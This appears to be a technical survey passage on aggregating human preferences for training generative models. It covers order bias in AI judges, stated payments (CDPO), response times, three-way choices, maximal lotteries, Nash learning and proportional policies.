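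The proposed remedy, Swap-Pair, shows the judge only two images at a time. It asks about each pair in both orders and adds the judge's two log-odds for one image over the other, which cancels any constant preference for the image shown first. The sign of the sum decides the winner. To pick a single best image, Swap-Pair first discards any image that is covered, meaning that some rival beats it and also beats everything it beats. It then ranks the rest by their number of wins. Adding a covered image cannot change the result, even if that image beats the previous winner. For training, each image's reward is its number of wins in the group, with half a point for each tie.

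Chang and colleagues then trained an image generator with different rewards from the same judge. The table shows how often a separate preference model, HPSv2.1, scored the trained generator's image above the original generator's.

| How the judge was asked | Win rate over the original |
|---|---|
| Rate each image alone | 56.2% |
| Rank all eight together | 55.0% |
| Rank all eight together, averaged over eight orders | 62.1% |
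| Knockout tournaments | 60.4% |
| Compare each pair once | 62.6% |
| Compare each pair in both orders, count votes | 63.2% |
| Swap-Pair | 66.4% |

These results average 16 training runs per method, so they are stronger evidence than the many comparisons of reward methods that use single runs. Ranking all eight images together did no better than rating each one alone, so using ranks was not enough by itself to improve results. The gains came from Swap-Pair, which makes comparisons more reliable by asking about each pair in both orders. When each pair appeared only once, the first image won 62.5% of the time, which rewarded images for their place in the sampling order. Human raters preferred images from the Swap-Pair generator to those from the generator trained on joint rankings in 58.6% of 1,500 judgments. Swap-Pair needs 56 questions per group, compared with one for joint ranking, and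 each training step took 81 seconds instead of 44.

Adding an image that loses every comparison to the group doesn't change how Swap-Pair orders the other images. But Swap-Pair still counts wins, so adding an image that ranks between two others widens the gap between their rewards. The judge's log-odds contain some information about the size of each preference, but the training reward uses only their sign.

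## Asking people how strong their preferences are

When annotators split evenly between two responses, they may all be nearly indifferent and choose almost at random, or half may strongly prefer one response and half the other. Anonymous comparisons look the same in both cases, so collecting more of them would not show which case holds.

Average utility is equal in these two cases because equally strong opposing views cancel, but it differs when one side cares more. Suppose a quarter of people prefer response $y$ to $y'$ by 10 units, the rest prefer $y'$ by 0.69 units, and everyone follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities. The first group nearly always chooses $y$ and the second chooses it a third of the time, so $y$ is chosen 50% of the time overall, although its average utility is about 2 units higher. Swapping the two responses in this example leaves the split at 50% but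 gives $y'$ the higher average, so the comparisons do not show which response is better.

Halpern and colleagues give the general argument. Let $\Delta_i$ be how much more person $i$ values $y$ than $y'$, and let $F$ be the link function, which turns this difference into the chance of choosing $y$. The comparisons reveal only the first of these two quantities, while average utility depends on the second:

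$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[F(\Delta_i)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_i\big[\Delta_i\big]$$

Because a probability cannot exceed 1, $F$ has to flatten out, so two populations can have the same win rate and different average utilities. If $F$ were a straight line, the win rate would determine the average utility.

### One evaluator and many prompts

Whitfill and Slocum prove a theorem about a different gap in the data, which exists even with a single evaluator. Two evaluators can rank the responses to each prompt the same way, and so give identical comparisons, but disagree about which prompts matter more.

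If an evaluator's preferences between models meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, a model $\pi$ has the utility

$$U(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Replacing $r(x,y)$ with $a\,r(x,y) + b(x)$ changes no preference between models, as long as $a$ is positive and the same for every prompt. Comparing responses to the same prompt cannot establish this common scale. Asking evaluators to choose between gambles over those responses cannot establish it either, because evaluators who weigh the prompts differently can still make the same choices.

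Whitfill and Slocum use money as the common scale. They asked labellers to pick the better response and then state the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Their training method, cardinal direct preference optimization (CDPO), minimizes

$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - w\right)^2$$

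where $w$ is the payment for moving from $y$ to $y'$. IPO also uses a squared loss, but with the same target for every recorded preference. CDPO sets a larger target when someone would pay more.

### 25,000 stated payments

Five labellers gave more than 25,000 judgments on responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They reported that stating a payment made each judgment take about 6–10% longer. In one judgment, a labeller valued replacing a spreadsheet error message with a proper answer about data structures at 6.34. In another, a labeller valued a more formal explanation of "nuclear family" at 0.13.

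On held-out pairs, CDPO predicted the payments with a mean squared error 56% lower than DPO's, which was trained only on the order. This comparison favours CDPO, since a method that minimizes squared error learns to make cautious predictions even if the sizes of the payments are mostly noise. Whitfill and Slocum also argue against the Bradley–Terry model because the payments are more sharply peaked than a logistic distribution. But the model requires only the random error in each choice to be logistic, and the true differences can vary between pairs in any way.

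Their most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for labellers to say which model they preferred overall. In 401 cases, CDPO favoured the labeller's preferred model 90% of the time and DPO 83%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO matched the labeller's preference 92% of the time and DPO 33%. This is good evidence that payments contain information about trade-offs between prompts, although it shows only that the payments agree with the same labellers' overall judgments.

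In a larger simulation, a reward model provided exact differences in value, and CDPO achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO. Real payments are noisier. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them, the results were mixed:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
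| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO gave up accuracy on style for accuracy on more important differences, as its designers intended. The gains were small, though, and depended on the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.01$ instead of 0.1, CDPO's unweighted accuracy was 65% against DPO's 50%. With $\beta = 0.25$, both scored 34%.

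### What a stated payment measures

Nobody in the study paid real money, but Whitfill and Slocum reply that experimental economists often find no major difference between stated and real payments. Uniform exaggeration would be harmless because it would only change the unit. Exaggeration would distort the results if people overstated some kinds of improvement more than others, for example by naming a high price for safety because it sounds responsible. For some labels, labellers valued a reference improvement at 1 and judged the others relative to it, instead of using dollars.

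The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so an improvement worth \$5 is five times as good as one worth \$1. This is reasonable for small sums. But people can't pay more than they have, so payments understate the value of avoiding a disaster, which is the kind of case that motivated the method.

Differences in wealth matter when payments come from several people. In the Pell Grant example, the low-income 20% of customers gain 20 units each from the information, and the others lose 1 unit each. If a dollar is worth more than five times as much to the low-income customers as to the others, total willingness to pay is higher for leaving the information out.

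Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's payments by their standard deviation, because multiplying a labeller's utilities by a constant doesn't change that labeller's preferences. That is true for a single labeller, but using the rescaled payments across several labellers assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, as equal-variance scaling does in welfare economics. They answer that they want to learn the developer's preferences, not to combine different people's. In that case, rescaling is a sensible way to correct for labellers who use dollars differently, provided that they all judge a similar mix of prompts. Otherwise, a labeller who happened to get the most important prompts would have their payments shrunk, even though those prompts warranted larger payments.

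People also have an incentive to exaggerate if their answers affect a system they use, because they never have to pay the amounts they state. Rescaling stops someone from inflating every answer, but not from putting most of their total on one issue. The labellers in this study had little reason to exaggerate, since they earned about \$15 an hour plus bonuses for accuracy. But because accuracy was measured by agreement, the bonuses may have encouraged them to guess what others would say.

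### Two answers from one person

Less demanding methods ask people for more choices instead of numbers. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) compares how often two people disagree on a question with how often one person gives different answers when asked twice. If everyone is indifferent, both rates are 50%. If half of the people prefer $y$ by 3 units and the other half prefer $y'$ by 3 units, two people still disagree half the time, but one person gives different answers only 9% of the time. Letting people say they have no preference identifies a third possibility, that they otherwise choose only because they must.

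Asking the same question again works only if people do not remember their previous answer. It also cannot distinguish a strong preference from a very strong one, because someone with either will give the same answer twice.

Two answers to different questions can reveal more if preferences have a known structure. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that the squares of the person's weights add up to 1. Let $\theta$ be the list of weights, let $q$ be the difference in features between two responses, and let $s$ be 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 otherwise. If the directions of $q$ are random, then averaging over questions and people gives

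$$\mathbb{E}[s\,q] = c\;\mathbb{E}[\theta]$$

where $c$ is the same for everyone because all lists of weights have the same length. One comparison per person is therefore enough to find the average weights, and with them the response with the highest average utility. This does not contradict the earlier impossibility, because the assumption of equal length supplies the common unit. It also requires developers to find pairs of responses that differ in every possible direction.

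One comparison per person still cannot show how much people differ. Suppose half of a population gives two features the same positive weight, and the other half gives both the same negative weight. Every comparison splits 50–50, as it would in a population whose weights pointed equally often in every direction. Asking each person one question about each feature distinguishes the two populations. Everyone in the first favours more of both features or less of both, while the second gives all four combinations of answers equally often. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, so a developer can also take inequality into account.

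Shirali and colleagues use paired answers to correct DPO. They approximate the population's choice probability by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\Delta)\big] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference in utility. Standard DPO keeps only the first term. To estimate the variance, they train a model to predict how often the same person would give two particular answers. Distributional preference learning also estimates a spread of utilities, but from unlinked comparisons, by assuming the shape of the distribution.

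The correction works well when preferences are moderate. If half of the people prefer $y$ by 2 units and half prefer $y'$ by 1, the true average gap is 0.5. DPO fits a gap of 0.30 and the corrected version 0.51. In the Pell Grant example, however, the correction makes the estimate worse, because the variance measures how widely preferences differ but not which side has the strong ones. If the students' choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, the true average gap in favour of including the information is 3.2, DPO fits −0.34, and the corrected fit nearest to that is −0.55.

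Shirali and colleagues also show how to learn average utility exactly if one person of each type judges every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a panel unanimously prefers $y$ rather than unanimously preferring $y'$ are

$$\prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = \exp\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big)$$

so the logarithm of these odds, divided by the number of types, is the average gap. The method discards every pair on which the panel disagrees. Consider again the two types of user who value the first response at 6 and 3 and the second at 1 and 9. They agree on less than 1% of comparisons between these responses. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct training loss that learns the best policy must discard all disagreements. In a test with simulated users, the method raised a reward model's agreement with true average utility from 89.6%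 to 93.9%. But they resampled each panel's answers until it agreed, which hides the cost of the discarded data.

### The best of three

In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) ask people to choose the best of three options. Suppose three options have the same average utility and people's utilities follow a normal distribution. Choices between any two options then split 50–50, however the utilities for different options are related. In a three-way choice, each option wins a third of the time if the utilities are independent and equally variable. But if the first two options are nearly identical, the third wins half the time and the others a quarter each.

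Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that if utilities are jointly normal, three-way choices identify all the average utilities and correlations, apart from the zero point and one overall unit. Much of this result depends on the assumption of normality, which is the only thing that makes different people's units comparable here. The assumption also rules out cases like the Pell Grant, because with normal utilities the option that wins a majority always has the higher average.

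The number of observations needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options, which is a serious problem when every response must be newly collected. On real data about sushi, jokes and films, models trained on three-way choices predicted people's preferences better than similar models trained on pairs, by at most about 5 percentage points. They often did no better than a standard model with independent utilities, and otherwise only slightly better.

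### How quickly people answer

Response times contain information that choices lose. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence that drifts towards the better option at a speed $v$, the difference in utility, and the person decides when the total reaches $b$ or $-b$. If we ignore time, the choices follow a Bradley–Terry model. The average time is

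$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

With $b = 1$, someone with a utility difference of 10 and someone with a difference of 20 both almost always choose the better option, but the second person takes half as long. Echenique and colleagues construct a weight for each response time, larger for fast answers, so that the weighted choices average to the mean utility difference. This works even if people are anonymous and each answers only once, and the researchers can estimate $b$ from the same data.

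One test of the method used choices between a small reward today and a larger one later. The target was the average of preferences fitted separately to 98 people. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the method's estimate had a similarity of about 0.998 to the target, where 1 means the same direction. Estimates from choices alone had a similarity of 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement was consistent but small, because choices alone already did well.

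The main assumption is that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. Under this assumption, a more cautious person, who takes longer, appears to care less. Reading time is also a problem, because reading two long answers takes far longer than the decision times the model predicts. If an indifferent person takes 20 seconds, the model predicts 2 seconds for a difference of 10 and 1 second for 20. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems.

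A deeper objection is that response speed may measure how easy a choice is, not how much it matters. People can reject an obvious spelling error at once, but may need time to notice a wrong dose. *Time will tell* (2018) avoids some of the modelling assumptions but aims only to recover the order of preferences. According to the paper, $x$ is preferred to $y$ if $x$ has been chosen at least as often as $y$ by every point in time. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a signal of preference strength in reward models without estimating the full distribution of those times.

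### Labels such as "slightly better"

Many annotators already record how much better one response is than another. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Llama 3 collected four grades of preference strength, then treated the top two as the same and discarded the other two.

Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. Training then uses 0.75 as the label instead of 1. The method works if the labels are right on average, and in their experiments finer grades produced more accurate reward models. But the labels estimate how many people prefer a response, not how strongly they prefer it. A well-informed annotator in the Pell Grant example would report that 80% prefer the shorter reply, so the reward model would make the same mistake with less noise.

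Other methods treat the grades as measures of preference strength. According to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference work used them either to require larger reward gaps or to give some comparisons more weight. A developer who codes "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as 1, 2 and 3 is again assuming equal spacing, and the usual problems of rating scales apply. Ge and colleagues avoid these numbers by treating a strong preference as a utility difference above a threshold. In their model, one such answer per person identifies the whole distribution of preferences, but only if everyone means the same thing by "strong".

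### Gambles between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future work use choices between lotteries. These lotteries have to involve more than one prompt to show how preference strengths compare across prompts. For example, an evaluator could choose between a model that is certain to make a small style improvement on one prompt and a model that has a probability $p$ of fixing a medical error on another and otherwise changes nothing. If the style improvement is worth 0.2 and the medical fix is worth 100, the evaluator should be indifferent at $p = 0.2\%$.

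Asking about gambles avoids assuming that utility is linear in money, but people often violate expected utility theory, and few can reliably judge a probability of 0.2%. It would help to ask about improvements that are closer in value, since the evaluator could link a small improvement to a large one through several in between. Gambles still don't provide a common unit for comparing the strength of different people's preferences.

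### Choosing what to ask

| Question | What determines the spacing | Cost | Trade-off it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated payment | Utility is linear in money | 6–10% more time in one study | Between prompts; between people only if money is worth the same to them |
| Two comparisons per person | A model of choice or known features, with a common unit | Linking each person's answers | Between people |
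| Best of three | Jointly normal utilities | More reading and many triples | Between people |
| Response time | Drift-diffusion with a shared boundary | Recording times and correcting for reading | Between people; between prompts only if speed reflects importance |
| Graded label | Assigned numbers or shared thresholds | One more judgment | Depends on what the grades mean |
| Gamble | Expected utility | Harder questions | Between outcomes for one person, including across prompts |

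Saravanan and colleagues propose collecting ordinary comparisons by default and repeated answers on a smaller subset, so that a developer need not ask every annotator the harder questions. In their simulations, however, each question had 512 ordinary labels and up to 64 of each richer kind, while typical preference datasets have one label per pair. Using a small subset in practice would therefore require a model that generalizes from the questions with detailed answers to those without them.

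## Choosing by pairwise preference without a score

Payments, repeated answers and response times are all harder to collect than plain comparisons. Some methods keep the plain comparisons and drop the score. They use only the share of people who prefer one response to another, so they don't need to assign a value to each place in a ranking.

### The maximal lottery

The majority margin of $y$ over $y'$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ minus the share who prefer $y'$:

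$$M(y, y') = P(y \succ y') - P(y' \succ y)$$

If 60% of people prefer $a$ to $b$, then $a$ beats $b$ by a margin of 0.2. Suppose also that $b$ beats $c$ by 0.4 and $c$ beats $a$ by 0.6. Whichever response a developer picks, a majority would prefer another one. A maximal lottery addresses this by choosing a response at random, with probabilities that make its average margin at least zero against every response, and so against every other lottery.

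In this cycle, the lottery picks $a$ with probability 1/3, $b$ with probability 1/2 and $c$ with probability 1/6. The table shows each probability multiplied by the margin against a fixed opponent.

| Opponent | From $a$ (1/3) | From $b$ (1/2) | From $c$ (1/6) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| $b$ | +0.07 | 0 | −0.07 | 0 |
| $c$ | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0 | 0 |

No option or mixture of options beats the lottery on average. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so halving every margin leaves the lottery unchanged. This is useful here because margins this large could not come from people with consistent rankings. Each person can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so the margins can sum to at most 1. Margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are possible and give the same lottery.

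The Borda count would tie $b$ and $c$, which each win 55% of their comparisons with the other two options, but the lottery gives $b$ three times the probability of $c$. Much of $c$'s Borda score comes from its big win over $a$, whereas the lottery weights each win by the probability it gives the beaten option.

Halpern and colleagues trace maximal lotteries to Kreweras in 1965 and to Peter Fishburn, who developed them in 1984. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. The lottery therefore selects A in the five-voter election, whether or not C stands. More generally, a maximal lottery stays maximal when a new option is added, unless that option beats the lottery on average. In the 100-voter election, b's party gains nothing by nominating b₂, because a beats both b and b₂.

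### Nash learning from human feedback

Rémi Munos and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in 2023, under the name Nash learning from human feedback. Developers first train a preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts the share of people who would prefer one to the other. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a cycle. Training then looks for a policy $\pi$ that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent $\pi'$:

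$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that people prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$, and $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Without the penalty, and if the policy can be chosen separately for each prompt, the solution for each prompt is its maximal lottery.

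The usual way to find this policy is self-play. One version, set out by Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, repeats the update

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{r_t(y)/\eta}, \qquad r_t(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

where $\eta$ controls the size of the step. The reward $r_t$ is a Borda score whose comparison pool is the policy's own current output. Self-play thus keeps the Borda score but recalculates it as the pool changes.

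In the cycle, suppose the policy starts with equal probabilities. The first update raises $b$ and $c$ equally and lowers $a$. With $a$ less common, $c$ has fewer chances to beat it, so $b$ pulls ahead. As $b$ becomes common, $a$ recovers because it beats $b$, which then helps $c$. The policy keeps cycling, but with small enough steps its average over many rounds approaches 1/3, 1/2, 1/6. Munos and colleagues proved that, with the KL penalty, the final policy can converge too.

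How much the extra rounds matter depends on how cyclic people's preferences are. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, studied a similar iteration for nearly transitive preferences. The first step is ordinary reward-based training, where the reward is each response's average advantage over the reference model's responses. The second step brings in the cyclic part of the preferences, and later steps add little. They also call Nash learning more pessimistic than reward-based training, because it trains the policy for a worst-case opponent, and they doubt that this is always the right aim.

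Training with a preference model takes more computation than training with a reward model. Scoring 64 responses takes 64 calls to a reward model, while comparing every pair takes 2,016 calls to a preference model. Self-play also needs new responses in every round, whereas standard DPO can reuse a fixed dataset. Tsai and colleagues' experiment used about 64,000 prompts over three rounds, with five new responses to each, so the model wrote about 320,000 responses.

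### What the experiments compare

Tsai and colleagues tested a practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, a self-play method from 2024, on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o judged the trained model's answers against GPT-4o's own. The win rates below include a statistical correction for answer length.

| Training | Win rate against GPT-4o | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 31.7% | 2,237 |
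| Imitating highly rated answers | 33.7% | 2,417 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 37.0% | 2,173 |
| Direct Nash Optimization, one round | 39.0% | 3,281 |
| Direct Nash Optimization, three rounds | 45.3% | 3,786 |

The gain over DPO is large but weak evidence for the game-theoretic objective. The Nash runs were trained on fresh responses and GPT-4o's answers, while DPO was trained on an older dataset. In separate tests, several changes each lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points, including removing GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4o was also the teacher, judge and opponent, and each result comes from a single run.

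The practical method reintroduces a score. GPT-4o rated each response from 0 to 6, and training used DPO's loss on pairs whose ratings differed by enough, usually two points. These ratings cannot represent a cycle of preferences among the responses to a prompt. Tsai and colleagues say that the theory's guarantees do not apply to this version.

Two other results come closer to comparing the objectives. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that in the original experiments on summaries, a policy trained by Nash learning won 59.8% of comparisons with one trained by RLHF. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found almost no difference between the two methods on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. Recommendations from reward learning beat a random film 77.8% of the time, and those from Nash learning 77.1%. That measure favours reward learning,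 because a film's win rate against a random film is its Borda score.

A developer can also apply the lottery without training the policy. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, sampled 64 responses to a prompt, used a preference model to compare every pair, solved for the maximal lottery and drew the answer from it. On summaries, this raised the win rate against reference answers from 62.9% to 73.5%, about the level of a model trained with DPO. The test used only 100 prompts per dataset. The method can't produce a good answer that the original model almost never gives. The paper proves that such gaps in coverage can hurt more with general preferences than with a scalar reward.

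### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues compare the methods by their distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x) - u(y)))$. From here on, $\beta$ measures how sharply choices respond to utility, not the strength of the KL penalty. At $\beta = 4.6$, a person picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time.

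Win rates hide differences in average utility because the logistic function is curved. Gölz and colleagues get around this by trapping the curve between two straight lines. When the argument of $\sigma$ is positive, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has a slope of 1/4. It lies above the chord from 0 to $\beta$, which has the smaller slope $\ell = (\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12)/\beta$. When the argument is negative, the two lines change places. Either way,

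$$\sigma\big(\beta(u(x) - u(y))\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\left[\tfrac14\,u(x) - \ell\,u(y)\right]$$

The right side is linear in the utilities, so averaging over people simply replaces each $u$ with the average utility, $U$. Now let $x$ come from the Nash policy and $y$ from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any allowed opponent, including this one, so the left side is at least zero on average. Therefore

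$$\frac{U(\text{best})}{U(\text{Nash})} \;\le\; \frac{1}{4\ell} \;=\; \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

which is close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. At $\beta = 4.6$ the ratio is 2.34, so Nash learning always delivers at least 43% of the best achievable average utility. The bound holds for any comparison pool. With a KL penalty, "best" means the best policy that stays as close to the reference model as the Nash policy does.

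No method can guarantee a better ratio from one anonymous comparison per person. Suppose 19% of people value response $a$ at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 81% value $a$ at 0 and every other response at 0.1. At $\beta = 4.6$, every pair of responses splits almost exactly 50–50. Response $a$ has more than twice the average utility of any other, but a method can't identify it from these comparisons and will rarely pick it by chance when there are many responses.

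Reward learning has a weaker guarantee than Nash learning. Without a KL penalty, it picks the Borda winner. The Borda score compares the winner with the best response only through the pool, so the proof uses the straight lines twice. This squares the Nash learning bound, giving 5.5 at $\beta = 4.6$. Gölz and colleagues found cases where the ratio is about $\beta$ when choices are sharp, twice that of Nash learning.

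A KL penalty can make the loss far worse. In the earlier example where response $c$ fills 99% of the pool, a small minority lifts $b$ above $a$ although $a$ has much higher average utility. As choices become sharper, an exponentially smaller minority is enough, so the ratio grows exponentially with $\beta$. The ratio has no limit if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently from the pool. The exponential case requires a comparison pool very unlike the reference model, which hardly ever produces $c$. It is an open question whether reward learning can do this badly when the pool matches the reference model.

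These are worst cases, and a method that does better in the worst case can do worse in ordinary cases. In the five-voter election, Nash learning selects A and reward learning selects B, which has the higher total utility if A's supporters like B nearly as much as A. The Borda count is also the best ranking-based rule on average when utilities are independent and uniform. Distortion therefore matters most to a developer who doesn't know how utilities are distributed or who worries that the comparison pool may be unfavorable.

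The ratio also needs a meaningful zero, which neither comparisons nor choices among gambles provide. Average utilities of 0.2 and 0.04 have a ratio of 5, but if we add 1 to everyone's utilities, the ratio falls to 1.15. On a scale from 0 to 1, even a disaster has a utility of at least zero, so we can learn little from a bound on the ratio about how much harm a policy might do.

### Near-copies, minorities and chance

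Exact clones don't distort a maximal lottery, because they only split the original's probability between them. But Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can change the lottery, however close it is to the original. Suppose $a$ beats $b$ by 0.01 and gets all the probability. Then $a'$ is added, a near-copy of $a$ that beats $a$ by 0.02 but loses to $b$ by 0.01. The three now form a cycle, and the lottery gives $b$ a probability of 1/2. This can only happen when the original contest is nearly tied, but $a$ and $b$ may still be very different answers. The reweighted loss for near-duplicates is guaranteed to avoid such jumps, provided that its measure of similarity is sound.

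Nash learning can still miss strong minority preferences. In the Pell Grant example, most comparisons favour leaving the information out, so Nash learning without a KL penalty leaves it out of every reply. If we rescale the utilities to run from 0 to 1, including the information has an average utility of 0.2, and leaving it out has an average of 0.04, a ratio of 5. On this scale, the students' choices have a $\beta$ of 20, for which the guarantee allows a ratio of up to 10, so this mistake does not violate the guarantee.

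Random output may also be unwelcome. Someone who asks twice whether to take a medicine should not get opposite advice because annotators' preferences form a cycle. For a poem or a dinner suggestion, a lottery does no harm, and language models already vary their answers. The randomness also doesn't represent minorities, since it appears only when there is no Condorcet winner. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the lottery always gives that answer.

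### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues go back to learning a score but use only the direction of each comparison. Their sign estimator searches for the scores that correctly order as many recorded comparisons as possible. Standard training instead uses the logistic loss, which can give less weight to people with strong preferences. If feature differences between responses are normally distributed, the standard fit is an average of individual tastes that gives less weight to people whose choices are more predictable.

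For the method to work, the people who favour the first of any two responses by more than average must balance those who favour it by less, in both number and degree. With this symmetry, two responses with equal average utility split the vote 50–50, and raising one's average tips the majority towards it. The majority in each pair therefore prefers the response with higher average utility. This makes the response with the highest average the Condorcet winner, so a maximal lottery would select it too.

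With unlimited data, the sign estimator recovers the order of average utilities but generally not the gaps between them. If utility is a weighted sum of known features and the comparisons cover enough combinations of them, the order also determines the average weights up to a common factor, and therefore the relative sizes of the gaps. The estimator learns more slowly, however, since its proven error rate implies that halving the error takes about eight times as much data. Counting misordered pairs also gives a loss with no useful gradient, so in practice Aouad and colleagues train on a smooth approximation.

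In the motivating example for the sign estimator, 70% of people prefer one option by 1 unit and 30% prefer the other by 3 units or more. Standard training chooses the majority's option, although the other has higher average utility. The sign estimator would also choose the majority's option, because these preferences are not symmetric and most comparisons favour that option. The method corrects errors from the shape of the logistic curve, but it cannot detect a minority with unusually high stakes.

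In a test with 200 simulated people based on real people's survey answers, the sign estimator reduced disagreement with the true average preference from about 12% of pairs to 8%. This result is encouraging because the simulation did not impose symmetry. But GPT-4o-mini supplied the simulated preferences, and real annotators may differ from one another in less balanced ways.

### A share for every first choice

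Kim and colleagues reject the idea that one answer should win. They want a policy to give each response with a probability roughly proportional to the share of people who like it best. Pairwise data don't reveal that share, but they do limit it. Everyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every rival, so the share cannot exceed the response's lowest win rate against any single rival. Call this limit $u_i$. The policy is

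$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the five-voter election, the limits are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0 for C. The policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, matching their shares of first places. The probabilities don't match those shares in the example of the eleven neighbours with a vacant plot. There the limits are 6/11 for the allotments, 5/11 each for the basketball court and the café, and 0 for the dog park. The café gets a probability of 31%, although nobody ranks it first.

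Kim and colleagues' method guarantees every response at least $1/\sum_j u_j$ of its proportional share, which is 69% for the neighbours. A developer can calculate this figure from the comparisons, but it falls when many responses have high limits. With $m$ responses, no method that uses only pairwise shares can guarantee more than $2/m$ in every case. The method also gives some protection against insincere answers, because a group with a share $w$ of the population cannot raise its favourite's probability above $(1+w)/2$. Under reward learning or Nash learning, a group can sometimes raise that probability to 1.

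The theory assumes that everyone has a complete ranking without ties, and it protects only first choices. It is also incompatible with always choosing a Condorcet winner. On the film data, the proportional policy gave each film at least 49% of its proportional share, while reward learning and Nash learning both gave some people's favourites no probability. The proportional policy beat a random film only 60% of the time. The gains were smaller with a 3-billion-parameter language model. When the simulated annotators differed in the style they liked, the policy gave each group at least 50% of its share, compared with 38% for DPO. When they differed in the level of expertise they wanted, the policy's figure was 14% and DPO's was 13%.

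A proportional policy chooses answers according to how many people prefer them and ignores how much those people have at stake. In the Pell Grant example, if every student states a preference without error, the policy includes the information 20% of the time, however much it is worth to the low-income students. The policy would also sometimes give a dangerous answer if a few annotators liked that answer best, so a developer would have to remove such answers before dividing the probability among the rest.
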